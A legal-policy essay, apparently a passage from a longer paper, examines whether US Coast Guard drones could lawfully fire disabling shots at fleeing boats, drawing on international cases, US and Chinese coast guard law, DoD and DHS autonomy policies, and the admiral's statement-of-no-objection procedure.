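Article 111 sets stricter conditions for hot pursuit. A country may chase a foreign vessel beyond its own waters if the chase begins inside them and continues without interruption. The order to stop must come from close enough for the people aboard to see or hear it. An aircraft that gives the order must itself keep up the pursuit until a ship or another aircraft takes over, and spotting the vessel is not enough on its own. A small drone that nobody aboard noticed would fail the requirement for a visible or audible order. A drone that lost its link and turned for home might interrupt the pursuit, which could end the right to arrest the boat.

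Software could record when the drone gave the order, how far away it was and whether contact lapsed, probably more reliably than a busy aircrew. It could also compare the boat's position with a map of territorial waters. But it couldn't supply a foreign government's consent, and a government that had agreed to a boarding might not have expected an unmanned gun to fire first.

### Three cases about shooting at ships

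Canty argues that the right to stop a vessel implies some right to use force, because otherwise anyone could evade the law of the sea by refusing to slow down. When she wrote, almost no treaty covered the use of force in stopping vessels. Most of the limits on it come from a few disputes between governments.

In the oldest of these cases, in March 1929, the US Coast Guard cutter *Dexter* sank the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian rum-runner, some 200 miles out in the Gulf of Mexico, and a crewman drowned. Two commissioners, one from each country, reasoned that the Coast Guard could use necessary and reasonable force to board and seize the ship, and might have been blameless if that force had sunk it by accident. But the *Dexter* had sunk it on purpose, so in 1935 they recommended that the US apologize and pay Canada $25,000.

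In 1961 a Danish naval vessel stopped a Scottish trawler, the *Red Crusader*, near the Faroe Islands on suspicion of illegal fishing and put two men aboard. The skipper shut them in and fled. The Danish captain fired solid shot at the trawler and hit it. A commission of inquiry understood his resentment but found that he had used excessive force by firing solid shot without warning and endangering lives without proven necessity. It thought the captain might have persuaded the skipper to stop by persisting with other means.

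The *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in 1999, gives the clearest rule. A Guinean patrol boat had fired live ammunition at a tanker that was selling fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The officers had given no proper signal, and they could easily have caught the tanker, which was heavily laden and could do only about 10 knots. Once aboard, they fired on deck and shot at the engine to stop it, and two people were badly hurt. The tribunal said that a patrol normally gives a visual or audible signal first, and if that fails it may take other steps, including firing shots across the bow. It may use force only as a last resort, and even then it must give a warning and make every effort not to endanger life.

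HITRON's procedure follows this sequence closely, and a drone could easily be programmed to do the same. It is harder to decide when firing has become the last resort, because that depends on what else might still work. In the *Saiga* case, the pursuers could simply have caught up. A helicopter crew chasing a go-fast and running low on fuel has few options besides shooting or turning back.

The long endurance that makes drones attractive for finding smugglers also weakens that argument. An MQ-9 that can follow a boat for most of a day gives a cutter time to get into position, or gives the boat time to run out of fuel. If the people aboard threaten nobody, a tribunal could reasonably ask why the operator didn't wait. In some cases there is a good reason. The boat may be close to another country's waters, where the pursuit would have to stop unless that country gave permission, or its crew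 may be throwing the evidence overboard. But these reasons depend on the particular chase.

### Heyns's case for a human judgment

The most widely accepted international standard for police shooting is the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990). They are not binding, but courts and governments often refer to them. Police may use firearms against people only in response to a grave danger of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are insufficient. They may shoot to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Where they safely can, officers should identify themselves and give a clear warning with time to respond. They should also get medical help for anyone they injure.

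Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, argued in a 2016 *Human Rights Quarterly* article that a machine can't properly apply such rules in policing. In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter for belonging to the opposing force, but a police officer may use force only because of what a particular person is doing at that moment. The officer also has a duty to protect the public, including suspects. Police must therefore judge in each case whether the person poses a threat, whether something milder would work, and whether the harm is proportionate.

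Heyns objected partly on practical grounds, because he doubted that computers could make such judgments well. Better software might answer that objection, but it would not answer his objection about dignity. He believed that a person who faces potentially lethal force is entitled to have another human being consider the case, and that an algorithm reduces the person to a set of data points. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control have no place in law enforcement. He did not object to remote control as such. Where people keep control and the machine gives them better information or more time, he thought they should meet a higher standard of care.

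The opposing argument is serious, and Heyns had acknowledged some of it in a 2013 report to the UN. A machine doesn't panic or want revenge. It can also wait, because nobody will die if a suspect shoots at it. If an autonomous drone hurt fewer people than human marksmen do, someone in a go-fast might reasonably prefer the drone despite the concern about dignity. Nobody has the evidence to make that comparison for disabling fire, and it would have to include the boats that human marksmen chose not to fire on.

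The UN Human Rights Committee did not go as far as Heyns. In a 2018 commentary on the right to life, it wrote that countries should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use respects that right. The committee applies the right to people outside a country's territory if its government's actions affect them directly and foreseeably, which would cover a smuggler at sea. The United States has long rejected such a broad reading of the treaty.

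Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, took a more permissive view for American police, proposing that the more autonomous a device is, the less lethal its force should be. Disabling fire is difficult to place on that scale because it is not meant to kill but uses a .50-caliber rifle.

### The reply that the target is an engine

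A defender of autonomous disabling fire could answer Heyns that the shots are not aimed at a person. The Basic Principles restrict the use of firearms "against persons," the *Garner* rule restricts deadly force, and firing at an outboard motor is arguably neither. If so, the software only has to recognize an engine, which is far easier than judging a human being.

The reply is fairly strong for an ordinary shot. Deaths from disabling fire are very rare, even allowing for interdictions in which the boat stopped before anyone fired. That supports the U.S. Coast Guard's practice of treating disabling fire as less than deadly force. The risk also depends on distance. The Coast Guard describes a case off Point Loma, California, in which a boat crew pulled alongside a fleeing vessel before an officer fired into its outboard motor. The risk of a stray shot is much smaller at that range than from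 a helicopter 300 yards away.

But an average is a poor guide to the risk of firing at a particular boat. In the 2016 case, the marksman aimed at the engines and a man still died. When a smuggler lies across the engine, a shot at it becomes likely to kill and legally counts as deadly force. The Coast Guard's rule against firing when someone might well be hurt therefore requires the shooter to judge where the people are and what they are about to do.

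The European Court of Human Rights ruled on such a shooting in *Alkhatib and Others v. Greece* (2024). In 2014, a Greek coast guard crew fired at a boat near the island of Pserimos to stop its engine, and a bullet hit a Syrian passenger in the head. He later died. The court found that Greece had violated his right to life, partly because the crew had reason to think the boat might be carrying passengers. Even when aiming at the engine, the crew had to consider who else was aboard, including people they couldn't see. That reasoning fits any coast guard, although the decision doesn't bind the United States.

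Aiming at the engine changes the legal category of most shots, but it still requires a judgment about people. Software that recognizes human shapes would help with people in plain view, but it could not easily tell whether a tarp covered migrants or cocaine.

### Which American rules on autonomy apply

The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which doesn't necessarily require a person in the loop. The directive permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. It counts a system as autonomous even if an operator on the loop can stop it.

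Parts of the directive would suit a police drone well. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so it would cover disabling fire. One exemption from senior review is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, but this would not include shooting out an engine, which is kinetic. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets an operator has selected, and the directive bars those on unmanned craft from choosing new targets when communications fail.

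The directive probably does not bind the Coast Guard while it is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Coast Guard is always one of the armed forces, but the directive applies to the military departments and other bodies "within the DoD," and its list does not mention the Coast Guard. The omission is probably deliberate, because other Defense Department directives expressly include the Coast Guard, by agreement, even while it is under Homeland Security. The directive would apply if the president or Congress transferred the Coast Guard to the Navy, as the law allows in wartime. The Coast Guard could also adopt the directive's standards voluntarily.

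On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the latest available. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the department to use the update to make its terms more precise, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons.

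The memorandum may apply to the Coast Guard more directly than the directive does, because the president addressed it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, among others, and it covers agencies that "serve a national security role." It calls for controllable AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A gun with a human on the loop could meet that definition even if the correction came after the first shot.

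Military thinking is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes April 2026 targeting doctrine that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine doesn't govern police work. But the Coast Guard borrowed from military aircrews when it first armed its helicopters, and may well do so again.

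### Homeland Security's own policies

The Department of Homeland Security has one policy on force and another on AI, but neither was written for armed drones. Its *Policy Statement 044-05* (2018) sets standards on force for all the department's law enforcement officers. Just Security's *DHS, DOJ and Customs & Border Patrol Policies* lists a February 2023 revision as the most recent. The department generally prohibits warning shots and shooting to disable vehicles, but makes an exception for Coast Guard and customs officers doing police work at sea. Because the exception is for human officers, it would presumably cover one who fired a drone's gun by remote control, but it is hard to see how it could cover software that determined when to fire.

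The AI policy, Directive 139-08, is more restrictive. It forbids the department to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, search or seizure, and the latest revision, effective September 2026, keeps that ban, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Disabling a boat to board it is a seizure, so a drone would break the rule if it fired on its own analysis, but not if a person piloted it remotely. Software could translate a stop order into Spanish, because support functions such as translation don't count as sole reliance.

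Supervised drones are harder to classify. If an operator approved the shot after examining the video, the AI output would not be the only basis for it. If the drone fired because the operator had not intervened in time, the AI output probably would be the only basis, although the department hasn't addressed this publicly. The revised directive separately requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health and safety, and shooting at an occupied boat is surely such a decision.

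The September revision also made these protections easier to remove. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the directive, including the prohibited uses, after consulting other officials and documenting the reasons. The officer could therefore set aside what is currently the clearest American rule against an autonomous police drone. The waiver can't override a law, a regulation or government-wide policy. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman pointed out that a waiver requires no notice to Congress or the public and has no expiration date.

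### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International negotiators are unlikely to fill this gap soon. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left its legal status open. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The agreed wording is "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

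The draft rules had already become weaker. In September, American and Russian delegates got negotiators to drop a requirement that a person verify a target chosen by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relayed a Washington Post report. References to predictability and reliability were also removed. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reported that governments did make some progress that month on the basic elements of a definition.

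Even a strong agreement might not apply to coast guards. The conference president said that the work would clarify which weapons are prohibited by international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A ban in war does not automatically extend to policing. For example, countries may not use tear gas as a method of warfare, but their police use it regularly. A government could sign a future protocol on autonomous weapons and still give them to its coast guard. The US government's claim that it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels complicates this, because the law of war would then govern the use of force against some of the same boats.

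*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Governments that applied this to policing would have to settle the argument about firing at engines. Under the proposal, a drone that aimed only at engines would probably be restricted rather than banned, unless its effects on the people aboard were too hard to predict.

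### China's Coast Guard Law

Article 22 of China's Coast Guard Law, in force since February 2021, allows the coast guard to take all necessary measures, including the use of weapons, when foreigners infringe China's sovereignty or jurisdiction at sea or are about to do so. This power is much broader than anything in the *Saiga* judgment because it doesn't require a threat to anyone's life. The law also applies in "waters under China's jurisdiction" without defining them, and China claims large areas of sea that its neighbors and an international tribunal don't accept as Chinese.

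The detailed provisions on police work are narrower, and unlike American law, they distinguish between hand-held and mounted weapons. Under Article 47, officers may use hand-held weapons, after a warning has failed, against a vessel that refuses to stop if there is evidence that it carries suspects, drugs or illegal arms. They may also use them against foreign vessels engaged in activities such as illegal fishing if other measures are not enough. Article 48 reserves weapons mounted on ships and aircraft for counterterrorism, serious violence at sea, and attacks on coast guard vessels or aircraft.

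Read literally, this would allow a Chinese marksman in a helicopter to shoot at a smuggler's engine with a rifle, but not a drone to do so with a mounted gun, because a drone can't hold a hand-held weapon. If the smuggler shot at the drone, however, Article 48 would seem to permit it to fire back, since the article covers attacks on aircraft and makes no exception for unmanned ones. Under *Garner*, by contrast, an American operator might be able to disable the boat when it fled, but could not use deadly force merely to protect the drone.

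Chinese officers must also give a warning unless there is no time or a warning could cause greater harm. Under Article 50, they must judge how much force is necessary from the nature and urgency of the danger, and avoid unnecessary casualties as far as they can. The law has no separate rule for a weapon that selects its own target.

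## The statement of no objection

Under Section 526 of Title 14 of the U.S. Code, which governs the Coast Guard, the person in command or in charge of an aircraft may fire at a boat that won't stop. The section does not require that person to ask anyone first. For years, though, Coast Guard policy has required clearance for warning shots and disabling fire from an admiral, who may be far away. The admiral gives this clearance in a statement of no objection.

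Because this requirement comes from policy, the Coast Guard can relax it without congressional approval, and began doing so in March 2025. Anyone planning an armed drone would therefore have two American approaches to choose from.

### How a crew gets permission

The detailed rules are in the Coast Guard's Maritime Law Enforcement Manual. Canty cited edition A as an unpublished document in 2000. A U.S. Coast Guard (2025) bulletin about drone flights near cutters cites edition H, so the service has evidently revised the manual several times since. The current text does not appear to be public either. Outsiders know about the procedure mostly from articles by Coast Guard lawyers and accounts of particular cases.

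The request starts with the crew that found the boat and probably passes through a cutter's captain and a command center ashore. According to Sinclair (2019), the answer must come from a flag officer, meaning an admiral. This is often the admiral in charge of a Coast Guard district. For example, in the case near the Dominican Republic in which a man died, a Coast Guard team aboard a Navy ship in the Caribbean tried to stop a suspected smuggling boat on January 1, 2024. The U.S. Coast Guard reported that District Seven, the Miami headquarters, authorized airborne use of force.

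District Seven's answer covered warning shots and disabling fire but not deadly force. Nothing suggests that an admiral's clearance lifts the rule against disabling fire when someone might well be hurt. Crews don't need a statement of no objection to defend themselves.

No public document lists what the request must contain. To answer sensibly, an admiral would need to know at least the boat's position and apparent nationality, why the Coast Guard crew suspects it, how many people are visible and what the crew has already tried. Without the position and nationality, the admiral could not tell whether the Coast Guard had any right to stop the boat.

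The timing is easier to establish. AOPA's *Hitron*, a feature in a pilots' magazine, follows a crew that tracked a go-fast boat one night in September 2012 from a helicopter flying 50 feet above the sea with its lights off. The crew matched the boat to a description from two federal agencies. Someone then contacted an admiral "a thousand or more miles away" for permission to use force, and the gunner opened the door and mounted the weapons. The crew waited until after that to switch on a blue light, illuminate the Coast Guard emblem on the tail and radio the boat to stop. When it kept going, they fired warning shots and then hit an engine.

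The admiral had therefore approved the plan before anyone told the boat to stop, on the understanding that the crew would fire only if the boat did not stop. In 2016, the *Mohawk*'s helicopter crew likewise had clearance before the first warning shot.

Permission given this early must last at least until the end of the pursuit, but the Coast Guard has not published a time limit. A limit could matter when the boat is far away. AOPA also describes a 2011 mission against a boat 90 miles away, in which the crew stopped on another cutter to refuel on the way. If an admiral had cleared that crew before takeoff, the boat could have met another vessel or entered a country's waters between the clearance and the helicopter's arrival.

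### Permission without an order

An admiral's statement of no objection leaves the decision to fire with the on-scene commander, who can still choose not to fire and must judge, at the moment of firing, whether the shot is justified. If the admiral instead ordered the crew to fire, the admiral would be taking over that decision. Under this policy, the crew can fire only if the admiral has no objection and the commander decides to fire.

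The arrangement makes sense because the admiral and the on-scene commander have different information. The admiral has lawyers, intelligence reports and contacts with other governments, and may remember that a similar boat last month turned out to be full of migrants. The on-scene commander can see how the boat is moving, whether the marksman has a steady aim and whether someone has just stepped toward the engine. The admiral learns these details only if the crew reports them, and by then they may have changed.

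It seems fair to divide the blame in the same way. The admiral would be at fault for clearing force against a boat the Coast Guard had no right to stop, or for not asking an obvious question, such as whether there might be passengers. The commander would be at fault for leaving something important out of the request, or for letting the marksman shoot with a person beside the engine. Sometimes neither is at fault. In the *Mohawk* case, investigators cleared the aircrew, and an admiral could hardly have predicted where the fatal fragments would go. Any criticism would fall on the people who judged the rifle and its ammunition safe enough for the job.

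A weakness of this division is that after a bad shot, the commander can say that an admiral approved it, and the admiral can say that not objecting is less than deciding. The commander's argument is weaker on paper, since the statute gives the commander the power to fire. A shot without a statement could be lawful under Section 526 and still break Coast Guard policy, and a statement can't make an unlawful shot lawful. The admiral's legal position is less clear. The section protects the individual in command and people acting under that individual's direction, and an admiral who clears a shot from a thousand miles away does not obviously fit either description.

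### Point Loma and the 2025 delegation

Junior officers have ordered disabling fire in the past. In October 1980 the 82-foot cutter *Point Francis* chased a lobster boat, the *Thomas E*, through the night in the waters between Florida, Cuba and the Bahamas. *Drug Smuggler Thomas E and the Service's first "Use of Disabling Fire"* (Laliberte, 2025) describes how the cutter's commanding officer, a lieutenant junior grade, tried a fire hose and machine-gun bursts across the bow, and tried three times to foul the propeller. At about 6 a.m. the cutter's gunner began firing into the hull. The boat surrendered after 55 rounds, and the boarding party found more than 27,000 pounds of marijuana.

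This was the Coast Guard's first disabling fire against a smuggler in 47 years. Laliberte does not mention an admiral's approval, but the lieutenant was probably not acting alone. The chase lasted more than nine hours, long enough for the Coast Guard to get permission from the Bahamas to continue it in Bahamian waters, so senior officers had plenty of time to object.

In March 2025 Admiral Kevin Lunday, then the acting head of the Coast Guard, formally allowed commanding officers and pursuit coxswains to decide for themselves whether to go beyond a warning. *Change to Surface Use of Force (SUF) rules* (Murray, 2025) reports that boat crews had previously needed an admiral's statement of no objection before taking that step. A coxswain is in charge of a small boat and is usually an enlisted member, not an officer. The change applies to surface use of force, meaning force from boats and ships,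 in all US territorial waters, which generally extend 12 nautical miles from the coast.

The first successful use came on the evening of March 11, off Point Loma at the mouth of San Diego Bay. A Coast Guard crew pursued a recreational boat with a 300-horsepower outboard and five people standing on the back deck. The coxswain, whom Murray identifies only as DJ, ordered lights and sirens. The man at the helm looked over his shoulder, sped up and began to swerve, then threw his phone into the water and turned back toward the open sea. DJ gave a warning and tried increasingly disruptive tactics. When these failed, he told a crew member to load four rounds, brought his boat alongside and gave the order to fire into the engine.

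The boarding team met no resistance and found three more people in the cabin, bringing the total to eight migrants, including two boys. An admiral would not have known about the people in the cabin either, but might have asked who else could be aboard. The European Court of Human Rights faulted a Greek crew for not considering that question. The question was less pressing off Point Loma because the shots were fired from alongside, but the new rules do not seem to limit coxswains to firing at that range.

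San Diego crews used disabling fire at least twice more that year. The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Shoots Out Smuggling Boat's Engine off San Diego* (2025) reports one case on May 10, involving an 18-foot cabin cruiser with eight people aboard, and another on September 28. In September, a boat that had seemed broken down suddenly raced south toward Mexican waters. The crew fired warning shots and then 15 pepper balls, and the boat rammed them. The crew shot out one of its engines less than 10 nautical miles from the maritime boundary, which a boat doing 30 knots would reach in under 20 minutes. The seven men aboard were uninjured apart from irritation from the pepper. The results so far are encouraging, but three cases are far too few to establish that coxswains make this decision as well as admirals did.

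### Whether helicopter crews still have to ask

The March 2025 delegation did not cover aircraft, but in its January 2026 progress report the U.S. Coast Guard referred to "new surface and airborne use of force authorities" for "those at the tactical edge." Its accompanying press release, *Coast Guard Releases Force Design 2028 Initial Update, Highlights Return on Investment* (2026), listed surface and airborne authorities among the powers the service had delegated. Some authority over airborne use of force has therefore moved down the chain of command, but the Coast Guard did not specify in either document who now holds it, or where.

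The Coast Guard may have copied the surface rule, so that aircrews can decide for themselves in US territorial waters but still need a statement on the high seas. This would fit the progress report's emphasis on controlling borders and its only example of the new powers in use, Point Loma. Or the Coast Guard may have delegated the decision more broadly, perhaps to the captains of cutters that carry armed helicopters. The drug seizures suggest this, because the report credits the new authorities with an increase, and a change limited to territorial waters would hardly affect seizures when HITRON does most of its work far from the United States.

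Later cases don't settle the question. HITRON's 1,000th interdiction, in August 2025, was on the high seas, about 372 nautical miles southwest of Acapulco. The U.S. Coast Guard wrote that the crew had fired in accordance with airborne use of force policy, and its *HITRON's 1,000th Interdiction* (2025), a congratulatory message from the head of the service, mentions "the appropriate Airborne Use of Force steps." Neither account names anyone who approved the shot, whereas the 2024 announcement had named District Seven. The omission could reflect a new policy, or a press officer may just have left out a detail. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Action Order 26-02*, from June 2026, refers to "improved delegated authority," but in a passage about the structure of headquarters.

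It is therefore unclear whether aircraft still need an admiral's statement before firing on the high seas. The old requirement probably still applies to boats and cutters there, because Murray describes the new surface rules as applying only in territorial waters. That limit makes legal sense because the United States does not need another government's consent to stop a boat in its own waters, so a coxswain off San Diego has fewer legal questions to answer than a crew off Colombia.

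### Speed and second opinions

Lunday defended the delegation as a matter of trust in frontline crews and called on-scene initiative a fundamental principle of Coast Guard operations. The U.S. Coast Guard's *CGPUB 1-0 Doctrine* includes that initiative among its formal principles, along with "managed risk," which could be used to argue for or against the delegation. In a video caption in *Coast Guard Station San Diego non-compliant vessel pursuit training*, Hernandez (2025) links the new policy to the Homeland Security secretary's wish to return decisions to the front line and adds that it should reduce the danger to crews. DJ told Murray that the change had made the pursuit "a lot quicker and more effective" and that his crew could now use its knowledge without additional pressure.

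Speed is the strongest of these reasons in coastal waters, where a whole pursuit may last only a few minutes. Waiting for an answer also puts the crew in danger, as the ramming in September shows. Speed is a weaker reason far out at sea, where a drone may already have followed the boat for hours. In the 2012 case, the crew got permission before showing itself. The Coast Guard has not published figures on how long admirals take to answer or how many boats have escaped while crews waited.

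An admiral commanding a district hears many requests and can hold them all to the same standard, while coxswains at dozens of stations might apply different ones. The admiral is also away from the chase, while someone who has been pursuing a boat for twenty minutes may badly want to stop it. Having to explain the reasons to a calm superior is a useful check. American police departments often let a supervisor call off a car chase by radio for much the same reason.

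Asking for permission also creates a record. Stabenow (2013), in *[from the vaults, 2007]*, calls the checklist for airborne use of force tedious but worthwhile, because it helps the Coast Guard make its case before it gets to court. A request to an admiral similarly records what the crew knew and believed before anyone fired. Video is a poor substitute because it can show that a man was standing near the engine, but not whether the commander had noticed him.

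How much restraint admirals provide depends on how often they refuse requests, which the Coast Guard has not published either. The delegation has removed a real safeguard if they refuse or ask for changes in one case out of ten, but mostly a delay if they almost never do. Even then, crews may have held back weak requests because they expected an admiral to turn them down. The service has also cut 14 admirals' positions, nearly a third of the total, partly to speed up decisions, so the remaining admirals may have less time for each request.

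### Asking permission for a drone

The old procedure could work for a remotely piloted drone with few changes. The operator or the cutter's captain would describe the boat, and an admiral would reply. The procedure matters to the legal case for such a drone because Sinclair's view that a person remains in command of the drone depends on the Coast Guard continuing to request and provide statements of no objection.

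The biggest difference is that the admiral could watch the drone's video. An admiral who has only a spoken description has good reason to leave the last decision to the crew. An admiral who sees the same picture as the operator may be tempted to say when to shoot, and the statement of no objection would then in effect become an order. The admiral would also find it harder to escape blame, because if a smuggler lay down across the engine in view of both of them, the admiral could no longer claim not to have known.

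The reasons for delegating are also weaker when the operator is ashore. Lunday wanted to empower people on the scene, but there may be no law enforcement personnel there. An operator in an office is in no danger while waiting for an answer, and a drone with many hours of fuel can usually keep following the boat. Still, an operator who has watched the same boat all afternoon has knowledge that an admiral who joins at the end lacks, such as how the people aboard behave and how far to trust the camera. This is a fair argument for letting the operator decide, provided the operator has been watching and did not just sit down in response to a software alert.

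The surface delegation is for commanding officers and pursuit coxswains, so it would not cover such an operator in any case. Contractors now fly the Coast Guard's medium-range drones, and the service seems very unlikely to give a contractor's employee the power to order gunfire. The captain of the cutter that launched the drone would be a more likely choice. If the cutter were close behind, the captain would also be nearer to the boat than anyone else in the chain of command.

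The Coast Guard would then have to decide how much a single approval covers. Approving each shot is unrealistic, at least for an admiral. The marksman in the *Stone*'s helicopter fired more than 30 rounds to stop three boats, and no one ashore could have considered each shot separately. Approval for one boat at a time fits the public cases better, because the crew is describing a particular vessel. This becomes awkward when the crew expects one boat and finds four, as the *Stone*'s did. An admiral could give one approval for the whole group, but some of the boats might belong to fishermen.

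Approving a whole patrol would amount to delegation, because the admiral would know nothing about the boats the drone might meet. That might be acceptable for a helicopter, whose crew still has to judge every boat, but nobody would make that judgment with an autonomous drone. The admiral would be confirming little more than that the software was fit for use in a certain area.

A statement of no objection is a reasonable safeguard only because someone else has to decide to fire. If a drone's operator is on the loop, able to stop a shot but not required to approve it, the operator also only has to not object. The drone could then fire because an admiral did not object an hour earlier and the operator does not object now, without anyone having decided to shoot at that boat. Putting the operator in the loop, so that the drone cannot fire without approval, would restore that decision, though people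 can also approve things without much thought.

For an autonomous drone, the admiral's statement might be the last human decision before the shot. If the admiral gave it as early as in the 2012 case, it would come before anyone had ordered the boat to stop, and no crew would be there afterward to judge whether the people aboard had understood the order. The Coast Guard could reduce this problem by making the drone wait for a second clearance after the boat refused to stop. That would take time and a working radio link, and off San Diego the boat might reach Mexican waters first. In the open Pacific, the boat would seldom escape because of the delay.

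## Who is in command of a drone, and who is indemnified

Section 526 gives the individual "in command or in charge" of the pursuing aircraft the power to fire and protection from penalties and damages for doing so. In a helicopter, that individual is one of the two pilots. A drone might have a pilot in Texas, a gunner at the next console, a captain on a cutter and a company that owns the airframe. An autonomous drone might fire before any of them knows about the boat.

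### What section 526 allows

According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard*, the section descends from the Revised Statutes, a federal code of the 1870s, and by 1949 it also covered aircraft that stop vessels. Congress renumbered it in December 2018, so older legal writing refers to it as section 637.

The section allows firing only at a vessel "liable to seizure or examination" that does not stop. It gives no power to shoot at a boat the Coast Guard had no right to board. The people in the boat must also have ignored either an order to stop or a pursuit by a craft that has displayed its ensign, pennant or other official insignia. In HITRON's 1,000th interdiction, the crew gave the order by radio and with warning shots, the U.S. Coast Guard reported. Sinclair's 2019 article on armed Coast Guard drones relies on the pursuit alternative to avoid the question of whether a drone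 can order anyone to stop.

A drone can carry an emblem as easily as a helicopter can. The section requires the craft to display the emblem but does not mention whether anyone has to see it. Small painted markings on an unlit drone might therefore be enough, though they would be a poor way to identify it at the start of a pursuit. A court that later reviewed the shooting under the Fourth Amendment would surely want to know whether the people in the boat realized that the police were behind them.

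Before firing into the boat, the individual in command or in charge must fire a gun as a warning, unless that individual determines that the warning shot would unreasonably endanger people or property near the boat. Congress added this exception in 2004. A machine could have followed the earlier rule, which was mechanical, but skipping the warning now requires a judgment. The exception is narrow, and does not cover a boat that is about to cross a border or people who obviously know that the Coast Guard is chasing them.

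The warning shot must come from a gun, so a loudspeaker and a blue light can't replace it. In *What About Drones?*, a post on a blog about the Coast Guard, Hill noticed that the service's research center seemed to be studying unmanned boats that fire warning shots, and asked whether disabling fire would come next. An unmanned boat could usefully fire the warning while a drone aimed at the target vessel's engine. But section 526 assigns both the warning and the disabling fire to one individual, so on a strict reading the same person would have to command both machines.

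The indemnity covers the individual in command and "all individuals acting under that individual's direction." It protects them from any penalties and lawsuits for damages over the shot. If the shot kills or wounds someone and one of these people is arrested or prosecuted, the authorities must grant bail immediately. Congress evidently thought an arrest was possible despite the indemnity. Sinclair nevertheless treats the section as protection from both personal and criminal liability, and considers it sufficient for armed drones. Whether an injured person can get compensation from the government is a separate question.

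This protection applies only to firing "pursuant to" the rules above, so a commander who skipped the warning for a bad reason might lose it. A person "in command or in charge" may fire, but the indemnity names only the individual "in command" and those under that individual's direction. The same mismatch appears in the version that Congress replaced in 1988.

In the Coast Guard, the difference between being "in command" and "in charge" is usually rank. An officer commands a cutter, while a senior enlisted member who runs a smaller one is its "officer in charge." Courts would probably protect both, since it would be strange to let someone fire and then leave that person open to liability. But the Coast Guard would be safer formally putting someone in command of an armed drone than relying on whoever is in charge of it.

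The section applies only to an "authorized" vessel or aircraft, which can be one of these:

- A Coast Guard vessel or aircraft, with no further conditions.
- A Navy surface ship or a military aircraft, if the Coast Guard has assigned one or more of its members to it under a separate law.
- Any other vessel or aircraft on noncommercial government service, if the Coast Guard has tactical control of it and at least one Coast Guard member is "assigned and conducting a Coast Guard mission on" it.

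Section 522, formerly section 89, is broader. Sinclair quotes it as allowing commissioned, warrant and petty officers to board and search vessels subject to American law and to "use all necessary force to compel compliance." Sinclair calls it arguably the Coast Guard's most far-reaching authority. It contains no indemnity, which is why section 526 matters to anyone who might have to fire.

Section 522 also excludes some people who might operate a drone. Petty officers, who are enlisted, have its powers, but new recruits and contractors do not. Hill's *U.S. Coast Guard announces new Robotics Mission Specialist Rating* describes the Coast Guard's new specialty for robot operators as one for enlisted members, so a petty officer in it could use force under section 522. A contractor could fire only under section 526, at the direction of whoever was in command.

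### Command from a distance

Command is divided even when the aircraft is a crewed helicopter. Before the *Stone*'s helicopter took off to chase the four go-fasts, the captain told its crew not to "do anything crazy." One of the pilots, Jamel Chokr, told the U.S. Coast Guard that there was "no way" they were not going after all four. The captain commanded the ship and could set limits, but a pilot commanded the aircraft and decided when to fire. If the *Stone* had launched an armed drone instead, the captain and the pilot might have been watching the same screen in the same room, and it would have been much harder to tell which of them had decided to fire.

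Maritime lawyers have argued about remote command for years, mostly in connection with rescue. The law of the sea places the duty to help people in distress on a ship's master, whom an international convention defines as "the person having command." In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Coito (2021), a Coast Guard officer, asks who that person is when nobody is aboard, and notes that presence on the ship has until now been the essence of command at sea.

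Coito reviews several views on whether a remote operator is "in charge" of a vessel. Paul Pritchett argued that the operator almost certainly is, because the operator sets the speed, steers, and decides whether to stop and help. The international collision rules offer some support, because they treat a vessel as "not under command" when exceptional circumstances prevent it from maneuvering as the rules require, and a ship under remote control can maneuver. Eric Van Hooydonk was less convinced, since a controller ashore does not do quite the same job as a captain, and international lawyers distrust arguments from analogy. Coito concludes that the duty to rescue applies to a remote operator, partly because the law should favor saving lives.

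That last reason does not apply to section 526. A court would have good reason to be more careful about reading "in command" broadly, because that reading gives someone the power to shoot at people and indemnity for doing so, while a broad reading of "master" gives someone a duty to save people.

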